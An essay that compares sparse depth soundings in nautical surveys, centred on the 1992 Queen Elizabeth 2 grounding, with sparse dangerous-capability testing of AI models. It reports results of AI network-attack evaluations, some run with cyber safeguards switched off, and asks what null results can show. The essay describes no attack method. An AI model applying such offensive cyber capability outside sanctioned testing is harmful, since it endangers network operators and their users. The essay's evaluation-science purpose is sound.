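# Gaps between soundings: what sparse testing of AI systems implies for claims that dangerous capabilities are absent

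## How sea depths and AI systems are sampled

For centuries, surveyors measured the depth of the sea with a lead line, a marked rope with a lead weight at one end. A leadsman lowered the weight from a slow-moving vessel until it touched the bottom, then read the depth from the marks. Hydrographers, who survey and chart waters, call a depth measurement at one place a sounding. A lead line measures depth well, but only at the spot under the lead, so a chart built from soundings could leave out a rock between two of them.

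Similarly, people who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for dangerous abilities cannot watch everything a system might do. They give it a set of tasks, run each one a few times and record what happens. Developers then use the results to argue that the system lacks some dangerous ability. Whether that argument works depends a good deal on what the tests left out. Hydrographers have thought about this problem for much longer, and modern charts show how thoroughly surveyors covered each area.

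### Measuring the seabed

The lead weighed about ten pounds, according to *Hydrographic Survey Techniques*, a history of surveying at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and its predecessors. The method was practical down to about 10 fathoms (60 feet) from a small launch and 15 fathoms from a ship. Surveyors fixed the position of a cast by taking sextant angles to mapped points on shore. They recorded the time, angles and depth by hand, according to NOAA's *Thirty Years of Hydrographic Automation*.

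A careful crew could make each cast very accurate. Scraps of leather and cloth marked depths along the line, such as a white rag at 5 fathoms and a red one at 7. *Hydrography*, a chapter of the navigation manual that American sailors call Bowditch, advises users to attach the marks while the line is wet, check them occasionally against a tape, and measure at slack tide so that the current does not bend the line. Most leads also had a hollow in the end for wax, which came up with sand or mud stuck to it, or with nothing if the bottom was rock.

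Even a careful sounding does not measure the depth ten yards away. NOAA describes the old soundings as accurate but few, and says mariners often did not know what lay between them. Ships still strike uncharted rock, as the liner *Queen Elizabeth 2* did in 1992.

Surveyors therefore plan where to measure before they start. A survey vessel usually runs back and forth along parallel tracks. How much of the seabed the survey observes depends on the distance between the tracks, called the line spacing, and on the footprint, the patch of seabed that one sounding or one track takes in. A lead line's footprint is roughly the size of the lead, and most later instruments enlarge the footprint.

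The single-beam echo sounder, which dates from the early 1920s, times a pulse of sound to the seabed and back. It gives a continuous profile of the seabed under the vessel rather than a string of separate points, but the profile is narrow, and *Hydrography* calls it possible "and even probable" that features between the survey lines will be missed. Side-scan sonar, towed behind a vessel, images a wide strip of seabed on either side. The image gives little information about depth, so surveyors often use it to find objects and then go back with the echo sounder to measure the depth of water over them.

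A multibeam echo sounder sends out a fan of beams and records a swath of depths in one pass. The swath's width depends on the water depth and the sound frequency. Overlapping swaths can cover the whole seabed, although the resolution still limits how small an object the survey can detect. NOAA obtained one of the first unclassified sets only in the late 1970s, and hydrographers did not adapt the method to water shallower than 50 metres, where ships are most likely to touch bottom, until the early 1990s. In remote places, much of what a chart shows may still come from lead-line surveys.

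In a wire drag survey, two vessels move side by side with a wire stretched between them at a set depth. If the wire catches on an obstacle, the surveyors raise it until it passes over, which gives them the obstacle's least depth. If it catches on nothing, no rock or wreck in the swept area stands higher than the wire. Surveyors learn almost nothing about the shape of the bottom from a sweep, but a ship's captain may not need to know the shape. Nicholas Heck of the US Coast and Geodetic Survey enlarged the method early in the twentieth century until it could sweep channels two to three miles wide, and American surveyors used it until the early 1990s, long after sonar was introduced.

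No survey uses the best method everywhere. A hydrographer may commission overlapping multibeam coverage where ships pass with little water under the keel, but settle for whatever passing vessels record in deep water. Both kinds of data can appear on the same chart, so many electronic charts include zones of confidence, which grade the quality and coverage of the data in each area.

### Testing a model for a dangerous capability

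The AI systems discussed here are general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. They write text and computer code, and with the right tools they can operate a computer for hours without help. A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as the ability to break into a defended computer network. Companies and governments rely partly on tests for such capabilities when making decisions about releasing a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts.

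To design a test, testers first work out how the harm would come about, including who the attacker is, what the model would contribute, and what the target looks like. For example, an intruder who already has access to a company's network might want an AI model to carry out the rest of the attack. The testers can't have the model attack a real company, so they write proxy tasks, which are safe or simpler tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. The full set of tasks and prompts is called the evaluation suite.

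In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for roughly this threat. AISI is a government body set up in 2023 and has studied more than 30 leading AI systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some of the test's tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". These mostly exercise one skill at a time. To see whether the model could combine the skills, AISI had built a simulated company network named The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

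Testers next run trials, each of which is one run of the system on one task. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reports ten attempts at The Last Ones, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and a rough measure of the computing it uses). The testers then score the runs. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of the ten and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. These results depend on the budget, because scores were still rising at 100 million tokens and AISI expected them to keep rising with more. Efforts to get a system to show its full ability, whether through computing time, better prompts, tools or extra attempts, are called elicitation.

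AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. It did not extend this conclusion to well-defended networks, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also reported that the model could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved the equipment that runs industrial plants. The model got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so the run, like a sounding with too short a line to reach the bottom, gave little evidence of how well it could attack the industrial equipment.

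The developer usually carries out the remaining steps, comparing the results with a threshold and deciding about release. OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The definition doesn't include a test score, so someone has to judge whether a model's scores show that it has reached that level.

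OpenAI took several weeks to judge whether the model that became GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. On 7 August 2026 it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that early results meant it could not rule this out, and it paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that some of the material might have been in the model's training data, so it assembled 20 newer flaws as a check. Experts also tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through both. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the threshold. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, and it planned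 to give only a small group of testers the most advanced cyber functions at first. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* with the release.

Private firms also test models. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on Astra, gave the model 226 challenges on real software and hardware, sorted by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, none in the top "Elite" class, and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but only 30% of the "Medium" ones, so the predictions of difficulty were at best rough. Irregular found that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with the account of OpenAI's experts, who saw it take over a computer through a hardened browser. Perhaps the two groups meant different things by "hardened",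 or gave the model different tools and amounts of time. Someone who read only one of the accounts would judge the model's abilities differently from someone who read only the other.

AISI has since returned to the question it left open in April. Its newest simulated network, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. There were 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

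### The comparison and its two questions

The two practices line up roughly as follows.

| At sea | In AI testing | What the pair has in common |
|---|---|---|
| Sounding | Trial | One observation, at one point |
| Line spacing | Choice of tasks | Settles in advance what nobody will observe |
| Rock | Dangerous capability | Can sit between observations that all look safe |
| Chart | Evaluation report | Guides people who did not take part in the survey |

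The threshold for danger also varies in both cases. A rock ten metres down is no danger to a fishing boat but may be a serious danger to a tanker. Similarly, how much a given level of hacking skill matters depends on the threat the testers had in mind.

Some of the pairs in this comparison already look weak. A leadsman who drops the lead twice in the same spot, at the same state of the tide, should read the same depth, but Mythos Preview faced the same network ten times and succeeded three times. Line spacing is measured in metres, but it is not obvious how to measure the distance between a capture-the-flag puzzle and an attack on a company. The comparison therefore proves nothing about AI on its own. A rule that works for soundings applies to AI trials only if the reasons behind it also apply, and that needs checking case by case.

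The comparison is useful mainly for two questions. One is what anyone can conclude from a clean survey. A test in which the dangerous behaviour did not appear gives a null result, and developers use null results to support claims of absence, which state that a system lacks a capability or shows a behaviour at less than a given rate. Such claims can be easy to miss. When OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", the level below Critical, it implied that the model lacked Critical abilities. Sol's failures on Zero Energy fit that rating, but it is less clear how much they add to the case for it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities from a Singapore meeting of more than 100 participants, write that current tests "are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour", and that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound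 on the worst the system could do. Taken literally, this view seems too strict, because it would make every null result nearly worthless. A wire drag that catches on nothing does rule something out, and it would be odd if no test of an AI system could do the same.

The other question is whether evaluation reports can state their coverage as charts do. The Singapore statement asks them to document the system version, the environment, the tasks, the elicitation, the success criteria, and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to the risk. Nearly all of these items describe the tests that were run, but a navigator also wants to know which areas have no soundings. A coverage statement for an AI evaluation would therefore have to set out what the testers tried, how hard and when, and what they left untested.

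## What lies between soundings

The gap between two soundings is the stretch of seabed that neither measured. How dangerous it is depends on the size of the hazard as well as the size of the gap. If two survey lines are 400 metres apart, a round sandbank a kilometre across cannot fit between them, but a boulder easily can. A survey can therefore be good enough for finding one kind of hazard and almost useless for finding another.

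The 1992 grounding of the *Queen Elizabeth 2* is a good case to study because divers later found the rocks and investigators could compare their positions with survey lines from 53 years earlier.

### The grounding of the *Queen Elizabeth 2*

Surveyors had measured the waters south of Cuttyhunk Island, Massachusetts, at least twice before the accident. The British inquiry, the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report of the Investigation into the Grounding of Passenger Vessel Queen Elizabeth 2*, describes both. The first survey, in 1887, used lead lines and recorded greater depths than the second. In 1939 the US Coast and Geodetic Survey, NOAA's predecessor, sent a ship with an early echo sounder. The crew's instructions allowed survey lines to be at most 200 metres apart in water shallower than 6 fathoms (36 feet), 400 metres apart between 6 and 10 fathoms, and 800 metres apart between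 10 and 20. The crew ran lines 400 metres apart around the site of the later grounding. The echo sounder was accurate to about a foot, and each sounding covered a circle of seabed with a diameter about 0.4 times the water's depth. The shallowest depth the crew found near the site, 39 feet, went onto the charts.

Under the spacing rule, surveyors needed to know roughly how deep the water was before they could choose a spacing for measuring it. The rocks that the ship later hit were shallow enough to call for 200-metre spacing, but nobody knew they were there, so the wider spacing applied.

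On the evening of 7 August 1992 the ship left its anchorage off Martha's Vineyard for New York, nearly an hour late, with 1,824 passengers and 1,003 crew. To make up time, the master, Robin Woodall, and the local pilot, John Hadley, agreed to raise the speed to about 25 knots. According to *The rocky horror show that left the Queen in a scrape* (Cathcart, 1993), Hadley did not tell the ship's officers about his usual route out to sea. When he turned onto it at 21:44, the second officer saw that the new course led towards a charted shoal. Woodall asked to pass further south, and Hadley agreed. Either man's original route would have missed the rocks, but the compromise ran close to the 39-foot sounding. According to the Nautical Institute's *93066 Grounding of the QE2* (1993), the second officer noticed the sounding but said nothing because he knew the ship drew only 32 feet 4 inches.

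At 21:58 the ship shook violently twice. Woodall thought the engines had failed. "I knew there was sufficient water in that area for that ship," he said in an account in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings of the Marine Safety Council* (1993). The hull had six gashes, one 74 feet long. Nobody was hurt, but repairs cost about $13.2 million, and Cunard, the ship's owner, lost an estimated $50 million in revenue.

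The NOAA ship *Rude* began surveying the site three days later. Its divers found a boulder about 12 feet across, 34.2 feet below the level from which the chart measures depth. Something had scraped its top clean of marine growth. About 150 metres further along the liner's track, they found another rock at 33.4 feet, with steel filings and chips of paint on it. Both rocks lay between neighbouring lines of the 1939 survey. The *Rude* also rechecked the old 39-foot sounding and got exactly 39 feet, so the mistake was in what people had inferred about the water around it.

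The uncharted rocks were only part of the cause of the accident. Woodall had expected eight or nine feet of water under the keel. He thought the tide would add two feet, but it added only about nine inches. He also underestimated squat, the extra depth to which a ship sinks when it moves, especially at speed in shallow water. He had allowed at most a foot and a half, but the Marine Accident Investigation Branch calculated that the bow must have sunk by at least 2.7 feet. If Woodall had been right about the tide and the squat, the ship would have cleared both rocks by more than a foot. If there had been no rocks and the bottom had been 39 feet down, the ship would have cleared it by about four feet, even with the real tide and the 3.2 feet of squat that the British investigators thought it prudent to allow.

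The American National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1993) to Cunard put the squat higher, at 4.5 to 8 feet. Cathcart reports the American view that the ship would probably have hit the bottom even if nothing there had been shallower than 39 feet. With the actual tide, that would have taken about 7.5 feet of squat, near the top of the board's range, so "probably" seems too strong.

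The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the people on the bridge, who had not agreed on a route before leaving and did not properly check the new one. In a letter to NOAA, also in its *Safety Recommendation* series (1993), the board concluded that the charts were good enough to plan a course that avoided the 39-foot sounding, although they lacked details of the surveys behind them.

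### The chance of touching a rock

Was the 1939 survey ever likely to find those rocks? Suppose that the survey lines are parallel and a distance *s* apart, and that the vessel observes a strip of width *w* along each one. A round hazard of diameter *d* touches the strip if the hazard's centre lies within (*w* + *d*)/2 of the line on either side. The centre must therefore fall in a band of width *w* + *d*, and there is one such band in every *s* metres. If the hazard is equally likely to be anywhere, then

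chance of touching it = (*w* + *d*) / *s*, up to a maximum of 1.

In 39 feet of water, the 1939 echo sounder's footprint was about 4.75 metres wide. With lines 400 metres apart, the crew observed about 1.2% of the seabed. A boulder 12 feet (3.66 metres) across had about a 2% chance of touching an observed strip, while a shoal 200 metres wide had about a 51% chance.

By 1992, the British standard for such an area was a line every 125 metres, with extra lines halfway between them where the water was less than 40 metres deep. The table applies the formula to all three spacings, using the 1939 footprint for each. Cathcart reports that surveyors found at least 16 rocks in the area, so one column gives the chance of touching at least one of 16 boulders, assuming each is 12 feet across and placed independently.

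| Line spacing | Seabed observed | One 12 ft boulder | At least one of 16 boulders | Shoal 200 m wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 1.2% | 2.1% | 29% | 51% |
| 125 m | 3.8% | 6.7% | 67% | 100% |
| 62.5 m | 7.6% | 13.5% | 90% | 100% |

The closer lines cannot miss a wide shoal, but they would still miss any particular boulder more than six times out of seven. The chances given for finding at least one of the 16 boulders are probably too high, because real boulders cluster and a line that misses one may miss its neighbours too.

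Even 2% is too high, because it counts a boulder as touched if the edge of the strip grazes it and assumes that the crew observed the whole length of every line. The echo sounder kept no paper trace. According to Perugini (2009), in *Grounding of the Queen Elizabeth 2 (response)*, an operator watched a flashing light on a dial and wrote down the depth at regular intervals. Nick Perugini, who commanded the *Rude* during the 1992 survey, says the seabed there has boulders 20 feet high on bases only 20 feet wide, which a narrow-beam sounder could easily miss even with lines 10 metres apart. By the formula, if the beam's width is negligible, a boulder 6 metres wide has about a 60% chance of lying under one of those lines, so such a survey would miss roughly four in ten.

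Closer spacing is also a slow way to find small objects. Halving the distance between the lines doubles the chance of touching one, but it doubles the distance the vessel must travel. To be certain of touching every 12-foot boulder with the 1939 echo sounder, the crew would have needed lines about 8.4 metres apart, which means nearly 48 times as much track.

Widening the strip works better. Once *w* is as large as *s*, the chance of finding a hazard is 1, however small it is, provided that the instrument can detect it. Side-scan sonar can do this, so British practice in 1992 required both the closer lines and full side-scan coverage in such waters.

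A lead line does worse than any of these methods, because it observes points. Suppose that surveyors drop the lead at every corner of a square grid with spacing *s*. They hit a round hazard of diameter *d* if one of the corners falls inside it. As long as the hazard is no wider than the spacing,

chance of hitting it = π*d*² / (4*s*²),

which is the area of the hazard divided by the area of one grid square. With a sounding every 100 metres in each direction, a 12-foot boulder has about a 0.1% chance of a hit. A shoal 50 metres wide has about a 20% chance, whereas continuous lines at the same spacing would have at least a 50% chance of crossing it. A hazard half as wide is only a quarter as likely to be hit. To be certain of a hit, the hazard has to be about 1.4 times as wide as the spacing, because the points furthest from any sounding are in the middle of the squares.

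These are the chances of finding a hazard that exists. The chance that a hazard remains after a survey finds nothing also depends on how common such hazards are. But if a method has only a 2% chance of finding a boulder, failing to find one is very weak evidence that no boulder is there. Someone who initially thought a boulder was as likely as not should still put the probability at about 49.5% after the survey.

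### When neighbouring soundings are informative

People still rely on old charts despite these figures, and Perugini calls groundings that involve charts extremely rare. This is partly because most of the sea is much deeper than any ship's keel, and partly because surveyors assume that the seabed between soundings is much like the seabed on either side.

Suppose a surveyor knows that the seabed in some area never rises by more than one metre in 50. Soundings along lines 400 metres apart cover only about 1% of the bottom, but they rule out any rise of more than four metres between the lines, because no point there is more than 200 metres from a line. This guarantee depends on the slope limit as well as the soundings, so the surveyor needs a separate reason to believe the limit.

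Surveyors had no such reason to assume a smooth bottom off Cuttyhunk Island. Glaciers left a mixture of clay, sand, pebbles and boulders there, and a boulder can sit on an otherwise flat stretch of seabed. If it is 20 feet high and 20 feet wide, its sides rise at least two feet for every foot across. To rule out even a five-foot rise, surveyors could leave no more than five feet between observed strips. Because they could not assume the bottom was smooth between strips, they had only the 2% to rely on.

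A navigator can sometimes see from the chart that it is unsafe to infer the depths between soundings from the soundings themselves. The tanker *Ennerdale* struck a pinnacle of rock in the Seychelles in 1970 and sank. According to Hydro International's *Casualties of the Nautical Chart*, the ship drew 12 metres and the chart showed 16.5 metres of water over the pinnacle, but the true least depth was 10.8 metres. The leadsmen had found the pinnacle without finding its highest point. The chart's title identified its source as a nineteenth-century lead-line survey, and there were other signs of danger on the chart. The pinnacle stood out against general depths of 24 to 29 metres, with an 18.3-metre sounding beside it, and the ship was crossing a line of pinnacles and islets. The neighbouring soundings showed that the bottom was rough, and on a rough bottom a single depth is a poor guide to the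 least depth nearby.

The bulk carrier *Noble Hawk* had less local warning when it ran onto an uncharted shoal in eastern Indonesia in 2010. The shoal had only 5 metres of water over it, while the surrounding depths were 53 to 58 metres. A later survey found a least depth of 3 metres. Someone who looked only at the nearest soundings could reasonably have assumed the bottom was flat. The wider area did give warning, because the ship was crossing a large bay full of islets, reefs and shoals. Hydro International describes the shoal as uncharted but not unexpected. That seems fair for the bay as a whole, although nobody could have predicted a shoal in that exact spot.

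In 1973 the cargo ship *Muirfield*, which drew 16 metres, struck the top of an underwater mountain in the Indian Ocean, where the chart showed more than 5,000 metres of water. Even the wider surroundings seem to have shown no sign of the mountain. A later survey found 18 metres of water over the summit, so the swell of two to three metres that day was enough to bring the hull down onto it.

A mountain that rises 5,000 metres from the seabed would be about 20 kilometres wide at the base even if its sides climbed one metre for every two metres across. Surveyors could miss it only because soundings in that part of the ocean were extremely sparse. Hydro International quotes a 2010 estimate that there are more than 100,000 undersea mountains over a kilometre high, and that over 90% of them had appeared in neither ships' soundings nor satellite measurements. The *Muirfield* hit an enormous object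 and the *Queen Elizabeth 2* hit a boulder the width of a small room, but each hazard was small compared with the gap in the survey.

The three groundings do not give a failure rate, because nobody writes articles about the ships that crossed similar gaps safely. They show that similar depths at neighboring soundings are weak evidence of a smooth bottom when the soundings are far apart. Sparse soundings over a field of boulders can look just like soundings over a plain, because most of them miss the boulders. Interpreting the soundings therefore also requires knowledge of the geology. A surveyor who knows that a bay contains coral, or that a glacier once covered the area, should distrust a row of similar depths more than one who knows that the bottom is river mud. Anyone who uses the tasks an AI model has failed to draw conclusions about tasks nobody has tried relies on a similar assumption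 about what lies between the tests.

### Following up a suspicious sounding

A survey sometimes turns up evidence against its own premise. On the 1939 survey sheet, the 39-foot sounding is on one of the main lines, between depths of 52 feet and 50 feet. The surveyors have a reason to go back whether or not the reading is a mistake. If it is correct, the bottom there rises and falls by more than ten feet in a short distance, and other rises may lie in the gaps on either side.

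American hydrographers had written this into their rules. Hawley's *Hydrographic Manual*, published by the Coast and Geodetic Survey in 1928, recommends parallel lines because they cover an area most evenly and economically. It also tells surveyors to plot enough soundings as they go to spot every sign of danger, and to mark places that need more work before they leave the area. In this extra work, called "developing" a sounding, hydrographers run closely spaced lines across a shallow patch to locate its high points, and may then drift over these with a lead line to find the least depth.

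Nobody surveyed the area around the 39-foot sounding more closely. In *Grounding of the Queen Elizabeth 2* (Hydro International, 2009), a retired captain named Lusk holds the surveyors and their successors responsible for the accident. He quotes the 1931 edition of the manual, which called for a careful and complete examination of any sign of shoaling, "regardless of any prearranged system of lines". In his view, the main lines of the 1939 survey clearly showed the bottom rising, so the crew had to examine it. The agency's own chart division recommended more fieldwork, and the agency had decades to send a ship. Lusk also says the pilot would have avoided the area if the chart had shown the true depths. He gives the depth of the shoal as 30 feet, but the shallowest point in the British report is 31.5 feet, and the rocks that the ship struck were deeper.

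Perugini, a retired NOAA captain, replied in defense of his old agency. He argues that the manual left the 1939 crew some discretion and that their equipment was primitive. He surveyed the same boulder fields for more than four years and was often amazed at how many isolated rocks the crew had found. He puts most of the blame on the liner's officers. Theirs was the deepest ship ever to pass through Vineyard Sound, they had no figures for its squat, and they could have taken a route half a mile to the east through 60 to 90 feet of water. Still, he admits that he would like to think he would have developed the sounding himself, and he confirms that the office reviewers asked for this work but nobody ever assigned it.

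Perugini and Lusk are partly answering different questions. Perugini makes a good case that the officers could have avoided the accident with the chart they had, but this does not show that the surveyors were right to leave the sounding alone. Lusk has the better argument on that point, because the wording he quotes leaves little discretion once a surveyor has recognised a sign of shoaling, and reviewers at the time thought the sounding needed more work.

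It is less clear whether a follow-up would have found the rocks. The *Rude* found depths of 33 feet within 200 metres of the old sounding, so a search of the 400-metre square centred on that sounding would have covered them. To be sure that its beam touched every 12-foot boulder in the square, a launch with the 1939 echo sounder would have had to run about 48 lines 8.4 metres apart, or 19 kilometres in all. That is not very far, but a crew fixing its position by sextant would have struggled to keep the lines that close together. The *Rude*, with much better equipment, took three days to cover a small area at 10-metre spacing.

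A coarser search might have been enough, though. By the figures in the table, lines 62.5 metres apart would have had up to a 90% chance of touching at least one of 16 boulders. One more shallow reading would have confirmed that the bottom was rough, and the agency could then have marked the whole patch as foul ground or swept it with a wire. The commander of the 1939 survey had already suggested a wire drag for other areas on the same sheet. A wire set at 36 feet would have caught on both rocks the liner hit. A crew can follow up an odd sounding without mapping everything around it, as long as it learns enough to stop treating the area as smooth.

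Cunard sued the US government in 1994, claiming it had been negligent in not developing the sounding. NOAA answered that its surveyors could choose which soundings to develop, and that in 1939 the spot was outside the normal shipping lanes and no ship of that size used those waters. After a trial in 1997, the judge dismissed the case.

The judgment does not settle whether the survey was good, because in American law such suits can turn on whether a rule left officials a choice, as Torruella (2003) explains in *Limar Shipping Ltd. and OMI Corp. v. United States of America*. In that case, the owners of a tanker that scraped the bottom of Boston Harbor in 1996 argued that the government should have used a survey with closer lines and more frequent soundings. They lost because no rule had required one. The owners of the *Glacier Bay*, a tanker that hit an uncharted rock in Alaska, got further.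 In 1995 an appeals court held that the government's discretion did not bar their claim over the work of NOAA's surveyors, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Glacier Bay* (1995). The government can therefore avoid liability for a surveyor's poor decision if the rules left that decision to the surveyor.

Following up also means passing the warning on, and this can fail long after the survey. In 2005 the submarine USS *San Francisco* hit an underwater mountain southeast of Guam that was missing from the chart in use. Hydro International reports that other charts showed discoloured water there, a sign of a possible shoal, and that investigators thought someone should have copied the information across. A warning also failed to carry over between charts on the *Queen Elizabeth 2*. The navigator had shaded the water around the 39-foot sounding on one chart as a warning. He left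 it unshaded on the next chart because he expected the ship to be past the danger by then, and the officers used that second chart to draw a new course across the same water.

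## How nautical charts state their coverage

The Marine Accident Investigation Branch complained that neither of the British charts in use on the *Queen Elizabeth 2* gave the date of the surveys behind it. Both charts credited United States government charts, so the officers could see which country the depths came from but not that they dated from a 1939 survey. The investigators concluded that the frequent, evenly spaced soundings near the rocks had deceived the captain. The *Mariner's Handbook*, a British guide for navigators, advised judging a chart by the date of its surveys rather than by how it looked, but nobody on the bridge could do that with these charts.

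The investigators recommended that the UK Hydrographic Office, which publishes British charts, print the dates and areas of foreign surveys wherever it could. A survey date might not have helped much on the night of the accident, because the officers chose their new course in minutes and, according to the investigators, had too little time to appraise it. The date would have been more useful to the navigating officer, who had drawn up the original plan a week or two earlier.

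### Source diagrams

A source diagram on a nautical chart shows which survey supplied each part of the chart. It is a small outline of the chart, usually placed in a corner, with boundaries marking the area taken from each survey. Labels give the surveying authority, the date and often the scale.

A navigator who knows some surveying can learn a lot from those labels. According to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch, British surveyors traditionally ran lines at most 500 metres apart for a survey at a scale of 1:100,000, and the 125-metre standard of 1992 went with a scale of 1:25,000. Both distances equal 5 millimetres on paper, so the navigator can estimate the line spacing from the scale alone. The date suggests which instruments the crew had. A crew in 1939, for example, had no side-scan sonar and could not see what lay between their lines.

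The diagram describes the survey, but navigators have to judge the survey's quality themselves, and they may not know when sonar came into use. The diagram also suits paper better than a screen, where users zoom in and out and the corner of the chart where it is printed is usually out of view. Electronic charts therefore show a grade for each area, which the charting office works out in advance.

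### The zones of confidence

National charting offices agree on common standards through the International Hydrographic Organization (IHO). Under its S-57 standard for electronic charts, every area with depths must have one of six zone of confidence (ZOC) categories, and the zones may not overlap or leave gaps. Each office grades its own charts and records the grade in a data field called CATZOC. The IHO's *Guidelines and Recommendations for Hydrographic Offices for the Allocation of CATZOC/QOBD Values* (2025) gives the following conditions for assigning the categories.

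| ZOC | Position accuracy | Depth accuracy | In 10 m of water | Search of the seabed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 m + 5% of depth | 0.5 m + 1% of depth | ±0.6 m | Full search; significant features found and their depths measured |
| A2 | 20 m | 1 m + 2% of depth | ±1.2 m | Same as A1 |
| B | 50 m | 1 m + 2% of depth | ±1.2 m | No full search; hazardous uncharted features "not expected but may exist" |
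| C | 500 m | 2 m + 5% of depth | ±2.5 m | No full search; depth anomalies may be expected |
| D | Worse than C | Worse than C | Worse than C | No full search; large depth anomalies may be expected |
| U | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

An area must meet every condition of a category, so falling short on one lowers its grade. A typical A1 survey uses satellite positioning with a multibeam echo sounder or a mechanical sweep. An A2 survey can use a single-beam echo sounder if it also uses side-scan sonar or a sweep. Without either, a single-beam survey is graded B. Depths recorded by ships on passage are usually graded C. Category D covers poor data and data that can't be assessed because the records are missing.

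The accuracy columns describe the depths printed on the chart, about 95% of which should fall within the stated limits. Only the last column describes the seabed between those depths. If the 1939 survey were rated C, the 39-foot sounding near the liner's track would be accurate to within about 8.5 feet. That sounding was in fact exactly right, but the danger was on the seabed between soundings.

Even the top grade, A1, covers only features above a certain size. In water less than 40 metres deep, a "significant" feature is one that rises more than 2 metres above the charted depth, and in deeper water the limit is 10% of the depth. The two rocks that the *Queen Elizabeth 2* struck rise only 1.5 and 1.7 metres above the 39-foot sounding, so neither would count as significant measured from there, although both would if measured from the next sounding, which is 50 feet. An A1 survey would very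 likely have found the rocks anyway, but whether the grade formally covers them depends on which depth the chart-maker prints beside them.

A note to the table also warns that it is "impossible to guarantee that no significant feature could remain undetected" and that new features may have appeared since the survey. These warnings apply to A1 and A2, the two grades for areas that surveyors have searched completely.

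Surveyors who have left gaps can use B's wording, that hazards are "not expected", only if they have some reason beyond the survey to think the bottom is smooth. The phrase would be too reassuring over a boulder field like the one off Cuttyhunk Island.

### Searched, thinly surveyed and unassessed

A navigator who sees no rock on a chart could be looking at any of three situations.

Where a chart shows no hazards in an area rated A1 or A2, surveyors have searched the whole area and found nothing that would endanger the ship, subject to the limits on feature size and age. In areas rated B or C, and most areas rated D, they measured only part of the seabed, so the absence of a charted rock is weak evidence, or almost none, that no rock is there. A rating of U means that nobody has assessed the survey, so the data could be excellent or useless.

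A thinly surveyed area needs a ship to take more soundings, but an unassessed area may only need someone to read the old survey records and assign a grade.

In practice, one grade can cover more than one of these situations. No grade is reserved for water that nobody has ever surveyed. When twelve charting offices described their methods to the IHO in 2021 and 2022, Britain and Denmark both reported using D for unsurveyed areas. Denmark had previously used U. A D on their charts can therefore mean poor soundings or none. India gives a U to some surveys by outside agencies even though it knows which standard those surveys met.

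Offices also grade the same kind of survey differently. France gives a C to surveys made between 1935 and 1970, and Norway gives a C to those made before 1950, so both would give a C to a survey from 1939. Japan gives a D to surveys made before 1966. The United States grades by measurement accuracy, so a careful survey from 1939 could in principle get a B. Finland merges A1 and A2, and Italy uses only D on its small-scale charts, whatever the quality of the underlying surveys.

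Australia told the IHO that category C is too broad. It includes both careful old surveys whose positions nobody can convert precisely to modern coordinates and soundings recorded by passing ships. The difference matters to a navigator, because an old survey might have covered a bay thoroughly but placed everything 200 metres off, while a passing ship might have crossed the bay only once.

### How much of the sea has a good grade

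A 2020 analysis put A1 and A2 together at about 5.5% of the area on coastal charts. On the remaining 94.5% or so, the chart gives no assurance that anyone has searched the whole bottom. These percentages don't measure the share of ships in safe water, because ports and busy channels get surveyed first and coastal charts also include a lot of water too deep for ships to run aground.

More recent figures from the IHO (2023) cover southern Africa and nearby islands. The table gives the percentage of chart area in each category in July 2023.

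| Type of chart | A1 | A2 | B | C | D | U | No grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.9 | 34.9 | 39.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Approach | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18.5 | 18.7 | 56.9 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| Harbour | 0.8 | 2.1 | 22.3 | 7.7 | 20.2 | 1.4 | 45.5 |

Grades improve slightly closer to port, but even on harbour charts, less than 3% of the area is in the top two categories. Nearly half has no grade, although some of that may be land.

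The Norwegian Mapping Authority's hydrographic service compared electronic charts worldwide from November 2021 and March 2025. *CATZOC vs ENC Usage Bands* (Ranka, 2025) reports that the use of U (unassessed) fell at every chart scale. Of the 72 producers of coastal charts, 49 still used U somewhere in 2025, but only one used it for nearly everything. Some uses are legitimate, since the encoding rules call for a U where a graded zone extends over land.

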